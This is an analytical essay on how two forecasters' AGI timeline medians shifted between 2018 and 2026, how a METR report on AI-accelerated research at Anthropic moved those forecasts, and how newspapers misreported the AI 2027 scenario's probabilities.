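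Medians don't follow that rule. In the example, there is a 76% chance that the median moves a year and a half later and a 24% chance that the milestone arrives. After two years, a good forecaster's median date will usually have moved later.

A better test is whether the forecast date has moved back by more than the passage of time alone would cause. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. If his distribution was log-normal with σ = 1, nine months passing without AGI would by itself have moved the median by only about four months, so nearly all of the shift must have had other causes.

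The test can also reveal a change in outlook when the forecast date stays the same. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. On the same assumption, two uneventful years should have moved it to about the end of 2028. Keeping it at 2027 implies that the news of those years, which included GPT-4, brought his forecast forward by roughly a year and a half.

Long runs of revisions in one direction are another warning sign. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland revised his AGI median five times, each time to an earlier date. If earlier and later revisions had been equally likely, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been one in sixteen. This is weak evidence because the revisions weren't independent, but quiet years between them should have moved his median later. He was probably reacting too slowly. Much of the field did the same. Ord cites Helen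 Toner's observation that people once called a timeline of ten or twenty years "short" and now call it long.

### The record from 2018 to January 2026

The AI Futures Project has published both men's AGI medians as far back as it could find them.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
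| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027, then 2028 in February | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's early entries are rough. The AI Futures Project inferred the first two from his forecasts on Metaculus, where he had given human-level AI a 30% and later a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. The November 2020 entry is the date by which he thought the world had a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Part of the twenty-year drop during 2020 may therefore come from a change in what he was forecasting. In 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, he moved his forecast from 2029 to 2027.

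In 2021 Lifland deliberately chose a late forecast. He discounted the views of people who work on AI safety because he thought they were biased towards early dates, or had joined the field because they already believed in them. He gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and raised that to about 20% by July 2022, after the two benchmark surprises. By January 2024 he had moved his forecast to 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but guesses that the reason was faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4. Even forecasters as open as these two partly reconstruct their reasons when they explain them years later.

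From December 2024, Lifland's stated reasons for changing his forecast are mostly about his own modelling. He moved it to 2032 because an early version of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI scored higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. He moved it to 2031 once the models were finished. In July 2025 he moved it later because of corrections to those models and because a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 after the first results from the AI Futures Model. Much of this movement came from Lifland finding out what his assumptions implied, which is a good reason to revise a forecast but weak evidence of whether AI progress was speeding up or slowing down.

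Kokotajlo's reasons for changing his forecast mix modelling with impressions. When he moved to 2028 in February 2025, he credited the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, but added that it probably convinced him because events had already shaped his intuitions, such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He forecast the end of 2029 the day after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. In November 2025 he forecast about 2030, because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

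### Earlier again in 2026

During 2026 the forecasters switched to narrower milestones, so their new dates don't continue the AGI table.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
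| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, both men also moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier. They revised their forecasts mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That change alone removes about one and a half doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling time.

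The AI Futures Project also cited revenue. By early February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than it did. Its reasoning, which follows the averaging rule, was that if nobody at those companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt one, so the fact that some did had to count slightly in favour.

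The August revisions were smaller, about seven months for Kokotajlo and five for Lifland. Part of the new evidence came from the surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of their coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues expected staff to exaggerate, but pointed out that exaggeration could explain the rise only if it had been getting worse.

### What METR found at Anthropic

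Three months later METR published the report that moved the group most. Its four researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw training data, computing figures, staffing records and test scores for models the public had never used, and they interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

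The clearest public evidence is a graph of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The graph includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. They raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, and they make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that a sceptic could argue this from the public models alone.

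Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how its researchers analysed the benchmarks, and that the acceleration falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Ramez Naam's explanation, that some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration was catching up with its rivals, would fit the lower number. It could account for part of the rise, but probably less of it in the latest months, when Anthropic's internal models were better than anything on public sale.

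METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

### How much of it was due to AI

METR tentatively attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted.

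But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found, according to Naam, that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much came from AI. This may be compatible with METR's finding, because METR ruled out training compute as the cause, and companies also pay for staff, data and the computing power that experiments use. If Imas and Garicano are right, though, 80% is too high.

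Outsiders can't check the figure, because Anthropic's redactions cover most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that helping other companies go faster would make the risks worse, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

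His reason is sensible, but it means that everyone else has to treat the 80% as the judgement of four informed people. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Mother Jones found that critics who spoke of METR's independence worried more about its reliance on Anthropic's cooperation. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public case. Perhaps it is, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about parts of the result. The redactions seem a better reason to widen the range around 80% than to raise or lower the estimate.

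The twelvefold productivity figure came from staff polls, which METR considered very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and informally, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

### From METR's estimate to a date

Lifland and colleagues used METR's two figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured multiplicatively, its share is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range, 2.4 at the high end, and 1.3 with the 1.4 figure that includes other companies' models. Since they used a speed-up of 1.2 for May, the low end would leave the group with little change to explain.

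Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because computing power and experiments don't speed up along with the staff. If progress grows with the square root of labour, for example, research labour would have to be almost three times as productive.

Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given this result less than a 4% chance, so the result should lower a forecaster's trust in the model. Someone who was 80% confident in the model, and gave the other 20% to a rival theory under which the result had a 30% chance, should now be only about 35% confident in the model. That is a good reason for the group to have looked at other methods, including a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought.

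| Method | Date for a SAR | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Extending AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | Leaves out the same speed-up |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, though growth may also be faster than exponential |
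| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Holds only if better software alone can keep the feedback going |
| Keeping the AI Futures Model's matching runs | February 2027 | Relies on a model that the evidence had just surprised |

Based on these results, the update's unanimous forecast was that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

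Mowshowitz's estimate for 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and a disagreement about slowdowns might explain part of the gap. His larger complaint is that the forecasters changed their forecasts too late. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Yet six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5. He argues that anyone who expected METR to confirm what the companies were saying should have changed their forecast without waiting for the confirmation.

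He is right about the principle, and the published estimates suggest that forecasters could have made part of the update in September. But they had a reason to wait, because AI companies benefit from sounding advanced. A forecaster who gave the companies' claims little weight could reasonably give more to outsiders who had seen the data. The report also gave new information to anyone who had thought METR might find much less.

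### How far the feedback might go

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew the more dramatic conclusion that if the acceleration compounds, what she called a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One such extrapolation starts with the two years' worth of progress that Anthropic has just made in twelve months. If the next two years' worth takes six months, the next three months, and so on, all the later steps fit into one year. But as with the faster-than-exponential curve in the April 2025 model, the extrapolated progress becomes infinite on a fixed date, however difficult superintelligence is to achieve. Cotra had also not worked on the report or seen its redacted parts.

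Cotra's reading of the present is better supported. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, progress must be at least twice as fast as its highest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

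Today's acceleration could be real and still not continue. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He divides this feedback loop into three links.

More capable AI has to supply more research labour. Davidson thinks the link between capability and labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability has recently produced a large rise in useful labour.

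The extra labour then has to increase the total research effort, even though computing power for experiments is limited. He changed his view on this only a little. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views, which he has seen economists endorse, but it doesn't rule out a later shortage, which he always found more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover and use them without larger training runs.

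Finally, the greater effort has to produce more capable AI. Some of the recent progress came because improvements had become easier to find, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good answers. That suggests a given amount of effort produces more progress than he had thought. Sceptics who doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration have to conclude that research effort was unusually productive, which strengthens the case that more effort will produce more capable AI.

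Davidson's distinction helps explain why the group, which expects a SAR in 2027, gave TED-AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A company can automate its researchers through the progress already under way, but it can reach TED-AI within months of that only if the feedback continues.

### Workplace data and newer tests

Naam also quantifies his complaint that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares the benchmarks with figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

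A gap of that size doesn't rule out an early forecast, because exponential growth closes it fairly quickly. Dividing a horizon by 33 or 41 removes a little over five doublings. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, regaining them takes about 21 months, which would move a date in late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The delay is longer if performance on real work also improves more slowly than performance on benchmarks, as Naam believes.

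Naam's argument applies fully to forecasts that rely on time horizons. It applies less directly to the November forecasts, most of which extrapolated AI's research skill or its contribution to research. It still applies to METR's doubling, because that describes well-specified tasks. Naam would like Anthropic to publish workplace figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which would test his objection better than another benchmark would.

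METR has since published results that outsiders can examine more easily. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported, from tests of public models, that the skills that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. The improvement supports the November forecasts with evidence from outside Anthropic's private data. Because the skills are getting harder to measure, later revisions to the forecasts may have to rely more on staff surveys and companies' own accounts. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its own pace.

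Within months, the passage of time will also start to change forecasts. Suppose someone gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year. If none has appeared by the end of June, and nothing else has changed, they should lower the chance of one arriving by the end of the year to 43%. If there is still none by the end of September, they should lower it to 27%.

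## How a spread of dates is reported as one year

Most people hear about revisions like these from headlines, which have room for about ten words and usually only one year. AI 2027 is a clear example of what headlines leave out, because its authors published their probabilities and later listed the mistakes they thought newspapers had made.

### From the title to the headlines

The spread of dates was first reduced to one year in the title of AI 2027 itself, although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both later. The team had held a survey to choose the title. Kokotajlo's favourites were "What 2027 Looks Like", then "Crunchtime 2027", then "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and he later said that only the last would have been an improvement. One defender of the title thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention. That is probably true, and attention matters to people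 who are trying to warn the public. But the correction was in a footnote and required readers to know what a mode was, so it reached fewer people than the title did.

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was summarising his forecast in a sentence or two. He wrote on X that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and added, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". He now put the date at around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. At the end of December the group released the AI Futures Model, and in January several newspapers reported a delay.

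The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, whose headline was almost the same as one in The Guardian, began by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* and an article in TechCentral.ie both contrasted the scenario's 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project quotes The Washington Post's headline as "The world has a few more years".

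The Independent's article included Kokotajlo's remark that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 all along, so readers saw both the mistake and its correction. The newspaper presented the remark as his explanation of the December model, although he had made it in November. It also reported a delay of about three years but gave a new date seven years after the old one, an inconsistency that an attentive reader could have noticed.

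### What the newspapers compared

In late January the AI Futures Project sorted the errors into three types. First, The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident a milestone would arrive in 2027, while The Independent had correctly described 2027 as the year they thought most likely. Second, The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared that old most likely year with a single run of the new model, in which every input was at its median. Third, the same four had treated the run as Kokotajlo's forecast, although the model's website was using Lifland's inputs.

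The 2034 date was therefore not Kokotajlo's, and it wasn't really Lifland's either. In January 2026 Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035. He had adjusted the model's own result to be a year and a half earlier, so that result must have been about mid-2036. The run on the website reached superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, about two years before the model's AGI date.

The apparent delay is smaller when the two dates compared are the same statistic from the same person. In the table, a year given without a month counts as the middle of that year.

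| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the story and in the website's default run | December 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |

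The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and a shift of two or three years in nine months is newsworthy, but they got the starting point and the size of the change wrong. Some also treated the absence of an extinction date as part of the revision. TechCentral.ie, for example, wrote that the update "sidelines speculation" about when AI might wipe out humanity. The update had no extinction date because the group had released a model of AI progress rather than a new scenario, and that kind of model doesn't include an ending.

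The authors are partly to blame. They admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently, so a reporter would have had to search for the figures needed for a fair comparison. Their website stated at the top left that the default run used Lifland's inputs. After the articles appeared, they switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs, which fixed the attribution. But visitors still saw one run with one set of dates first, which could mislead them in the same way as a title with one year in it.

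In a reply under its post, the AI Futures Project said it had requested corrections through each publication's contact address, and that the only one to answer denied any error. A commenter advised writing to the reporters and their editors directly. The team also considered renaming the scenario, but worried that this would have major drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something they had said from the beginning.

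On 2 April 2026, less than three months after the headlines about a delay, the AI Futures Project moved its medians earlier by about a year and a half. An April article in Observer still reported that the forecasters had pushed the likely arrival of AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. Those years look like the two men's January medians for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than AGI, and the group had already replaced them with mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay was apparently reported more widely than its reversal, at least for a while.

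### The charge that policy rested on a fantasy

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the scenario's influence. Vice President J. D. Vance had mentioned AI 2027 by name, and Marcus thought many of its talking points had reached Washington through popular podcasts that wouldn't let him reply. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled when Kokotajlo said his date was now around 2030. Marcus concluded that America had built its national policy, and much of its economy, around an idea that no sound analysis supported.

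Part of this complaint is fair. If officials thought the authors expected AGI in 2027, they were wrong about a document they took seriously, and its title had encouraged the error. Marcus had also warned at the time that people were taking a work of fiction too seriously. His worry that such stories help AI companies raise money is reasonable too. These authors wanted the companies to slow down, but an investor who hears that AGI is two years away may not care whether the speaker is frightened or enthusiastic.

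But Marcus didn't identify a policy that would have been different if the scenario had been set in 2030. A vice president mentioned the scenario, which shows that it had an audience but not that it shaped national policy. Marcus's earlier argument, that the future almost certainly wouldn't go exactly as described, applies to every detailed scenario and has little bearing on the date.

Marcus also made the opposite mistake of treating a possibility as if it had no chance. He wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Early in 2026 Kokotajlo gave it a 28% chance of arriving in that term, which is far from certain but high enough to plan for. Marcus was closer to the truth when he said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, which made arrival this decade roughly an even bet. Marcus's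 flat denial about Trump's term looks much riskier now that the group's members give AI at the level of top experts a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### How a year becomes a deadline

Academics who name a year might hope that people will take it as a median. Ord, writing for Forethought in March 2026, observed that most people instead take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. People also assume a narrow range around the year. Ord thinks that if Kokotajlo had said "four years", his median wait at the time, almost everyone would have heard something like three to five years. Kokotajlo's 80% interval was far wider.

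Reporting a spread of dates as a deadline makes an ordinary outcome look like a failure. In the early-2026 forecast, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028, but he gave a 73% chance that it would not arrive by the end of that year. If journalists had reported 2028 as his prediction, he would probably have to explain himself in January 2029, even if his probabilities were excellent.

Ord expected some of this to happen in 2027, because the scenario was widely known and many outlets had reported it as a sharp prediction. He worried that critics would dismiss a whole community along with the date. Since the November revision, however, the authors do expect one important milestone in 2027, AI that can replace a company's researchers. If the year passes without it, and without a deliberate slowdown, critics will have a real miss to point to. In the story, superintelligence also arrives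 by December 2027. If that doesn't happen, it will be much weaker evidence against the authors, but many readers won't distinguish between the two misses.

Ord also thinks that single numbers make people seem to disagree when they don't. People who worry about AI say that the world could change completely within a few years, and more cautious people reply that it will more likely take 10 to 20. He points out that both statements are true on his own distribution, because the first is about a chance large enough to matter and the second is about where most of the probability lies.

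### What could happen, what will happen and what companies hope for

Someone who says "AI could do this by 2028" may mean that it might happen by then, which is true of anything with a modest probability. Or they may mean that companies would be able to build it by then if nothing stopped them, but neither claim is a forecast of when it will exist.

In the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord objected mainly to the second kind of statement. He suspects that if the world agreed to a moratorium and 2040 came without transformative AI, many forecasters would say they hadn't been wrong, since companies could have built it. A forecast like that is hard to test, because nobody would know what would have happened without the moratorium.

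His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, defended forecasts of technical feasibility because they give a deadline for working out how to coordinate or how to build AI safely. Ord replied that this depends on the decision. A researcher choosing between small improvements to current safety methods and a slow search for better ones needs to know how much time there will actually be, including any that a moratorium would add. Both seem right about their own examples. A feasibility forecast is useful when its condition is stated, as in the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, which assume no slowdown. If a headline omits the condition, readers will take the forecast as a prediction of what will happen.

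Company leaders' dates are particularly easy to mix up, because the same two or three people have made forecasts, mentioned possibilities and set targets.

| When | Who | Statement | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything is most likely to come in 2026–2027 | Forecast of the likeliest years |
| February 2025 | Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will exist possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030 | A possibility and a forecast |
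| By April 2025 | Altman | OpenAI is confident that it knows how to build AGI | Claim about ability, with no date |
| October 2025 | Altman | OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Target |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI is 6 to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish | Forecast |

Amodei went from "most likely" in January to "possibly" in February for the same two years. Redwood Research had to ask what probability Anthropic gave to early 2027, because phrases such as "we expect" imply more than 50% but other statements didn't fit that reading. Amodei's boldest claim in February was about 2030, for which he used "almost certainly", suggesting a probability of at least 90%. A year later, AI 2027's lead author, Kokotajlo, gave about 50% for roughly the same date, though he had the more alarming reputation.

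Reporters often place these statements side by side as though they were rival answers to one question. Fortune (2025) described Google's view that AGI was "plausible" by 2030 as a slightly longer timeline than those of other leading AI companies, then quoted Amodei's expectation that AI would surpass people at almost everything within two or three years. But someone whose median is 2045 can also call 2030 plausible, so Google's statement doesn't show whether it expected AGI before or after Amodei did.

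Readers can also mistake a target for a forecast. TechCentral.ie put Altman's goal of March 2028 directly after the AI Futures Project's revised dates, so a reader could easily take the goal as evidence that OpenAI disagreed with the revision.

### How people read probability words

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's list of errors suggested that forecasters use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, and linked to the idea of "words of estimative probability". The phrase comes from a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates. In 1951 his office had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the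 wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" less than 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested these definitions in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Even when volunteers could consult the definitions, their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean far less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence worked better. Budescu and colleagues found the same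 pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries.

If readers treat AI forecasts in the same way, they will overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones when forecasters express them only in words. When an author calls 2027 "unlikely but possible" and means 20%, readers may think of something like 35% or 40%. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that AI able to replace a company's researchers would "likely" arrive in 2027, and some readers will have taken that to mean little more than a 50% chance. Observer's article shows how loosely people use such words. It said the authors had found AGI by 2027 "plausible", and a paragraph later called it "that prophesied AGI moment".

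Giving a numerical range lowered people's trust in a figure and its source only slightly in the experiments reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues. Saying in words that a figure was uncertain lowered trust more. These findings are relevant to editors, who might worry that ranges and percentages make a report look less authoritative. The five experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. They tested present facts, such as unemployment and migration figures, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts of AI. It still suggests that "between 2027 and 2050 or later", which is also more informative, may be a better choice than "lots of uncertainty though", the caveat in Kokotajlo's November post.

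### The climate pathway that became business as usual

Climate researchers had a similar dispute over RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway that many had presented as business as usual. Hausfather and Peters objected in 2020 that it required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies implied about 3°C. Studies that treated it as the expected future therefore overstated the likely damage, which Hausfather and Peters thought could also make the problem look hopeless.

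Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's total, a closer match than any alternative, and they expected it to remain the best match until about 2050 under current policies. They thought it was useful for planning for risks over the next few decades. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, and that projections of fossil fuel emissions were already well below the pathway. Others have pointed out that warming could release extra carbon from forests and thawing soil, so atmospheric carbon might reach high concentrations even if people emit less.

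Hausfather and Peters seem to have been right about the label, and the defenders right that a severe case is worth studying. An engineer designing a sea wall should consider a bad outcome that has a 5% chance, as long as it isn't presented as the expected one.

Researchers, as well as careless journalists, contributed to the confusion. The paper that documented RCP8.5 in 2011 used the phrase "business as usual" to mean a world with no climate policy, slow technological change and a large population. Other researchers repeated the phrase without those assumptions. The phrase "best guess" in the foreword to AI 2027 could mislead readers in the same way.

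The problem is easier to fix for AI than for RCP8.5, because AI 2027 gave probabilities alongside its story that newspapers could have printed, whereas journalists had no official probability to quote for RCP8.5. The Centre for Future Generations, which based its five AI scenarios partly on the IPCC's newer pathways, is more exposed to the problem that RCP8.5 had.

### One forecast in five formats

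Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for top-expert-level AI shows how the ways of reporting differ. The chance by each date is the sum of his probabilities for the American presidential terms up to that date.

| Format | The forecast in that format | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2030 | The uncertainty, and whether the year is a median or a mode |
| Median and 80% interval | 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | How the probability is spread within the interval |
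| Chances by three dates | 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 | The most likely year, and how late the latest dates are |
| Full curve | A graph with a peak in 2028 and a long tail to the right | Very little, but people often misread it |
| Several scenarios | Stories set in 2028, 2031 and 2040, representing chances of 28%, 35% and 37% | All the dates in between |

The only real advantage of a single year is that it is easy to remember. In this forecast, that year could be 2028 or 2030, depending on the statistic. A reporter who gives 2028 in one article and 2030 in the next will announce a two-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

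Adding the interval helps a great deal. According to Ord, the late end of Kokotajlo's interval moved from after 2050 to about 2040 between March and July 2026. Kokotajlo had come to think a very long wait was much less likely, which readers could not have learned from his median. But people can misread intervals too. In a 2013 study by Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn, some people who saw a graphic of an 80% interval for a day's temperature took its two ends for the daytime high and the night-time low. With an AI forecast, the likelier mistake is to take the ends as the earliest and latest possible dates, although there is a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside them. A reader might also take "2027 to after 2050" to mean that the forecaster has no idea, when Kokotajlo put more than half of his probability before 2033.

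The full curve contains the most information and is the best choice for specialists, but other readers tend to mistake its peak for its average. In *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* (1987), Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested nine kinds of display on well-educated people. Those who had to estimate the average from a probability curve tended to choose the peak, unless the graph marked the average. Someone who did that with Kokotajlo's curve would choose 2028, repeating the original confusion about AI 2027. Marking the median on the graph and printing the 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would prevent most of this confusion.

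Of these formats, only a set of scenarios can show how the world might differ if AI comes early or late. But scenarios take a lot of work to write, and a reporter can easily quote the most frightening one without its probability.

Giving the chance of arrival by each of three dates is probably the best format for news, mainly because it can be shortened safely. If an editor cuts two of the dates, what remains is still true and includes a probability, whereas cutting the interval from a median leaves only a year. The format also makes revisions easier to understand. Newspapers wrote that Kokotajlo had "delayed" his timeline, as though he had postponed a scheduled event. With fixed dates, the news would have been that he now thought AGI by the end of 2028 was less likely than before. The weakness is that three dates don't show how the remaining 24% is spread, so a report should add that Kokotajlo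 gave more than a 10% chance of a wait beyond 2050.

Ord prefers "we don't know" to any single year, and Wiblin gives it as his best one-line summary. The phrase is honest, and nobody will mistake it for a deadline. But Ord admits that it understates what the distribution contains, and according to the same summary of the interview, people may treat it as permission to carry on as usual, which is harder for a minister who hears that there is a 28% chance of transformative AI within three years.

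A report in any format needs to name the milestone, and most of the January headlines didn't. "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" attached the revision to an outcome that Kokotajlo had not dated in the new forecast and that happens in only one of AI 2027's two endings. An accurate headline of about the same length would have been "AI forecaster moves his 50–50 date for AGI from 2028 to 2030". A second line could have added that he gave it about a one-in-four chance by the end of 2028 and thought it might take until after 2050. The Washington Post's headline needed only the word "probably", as in "The world probably has a few more years".

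## How to judge a fast scenario after the fact

In April 2025, MIRI's reviewer expected that people would eventually look back on AI 2027 as too fast, because it would have left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. His examples were tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan, a major terrorist attack and the discovery that an important chief executive was a criminal.

A scenario can look too fast in hindsight even if the forecast behind it was sound. Suppose twenty independent events could each delay AI by a year, and each has a 5% chance of happening before the end of 2027. For each event, a writer who leaves it out will probably be right. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Critics can then name the event the writer missed, and few people will give the writer credit for correctly leaving out the others.

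Some verdicts on the scenario came before the period it covered was over. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) concluded in April, twenty months before the end of that period, that AGI would take longer than expected.

### What a missed date proves

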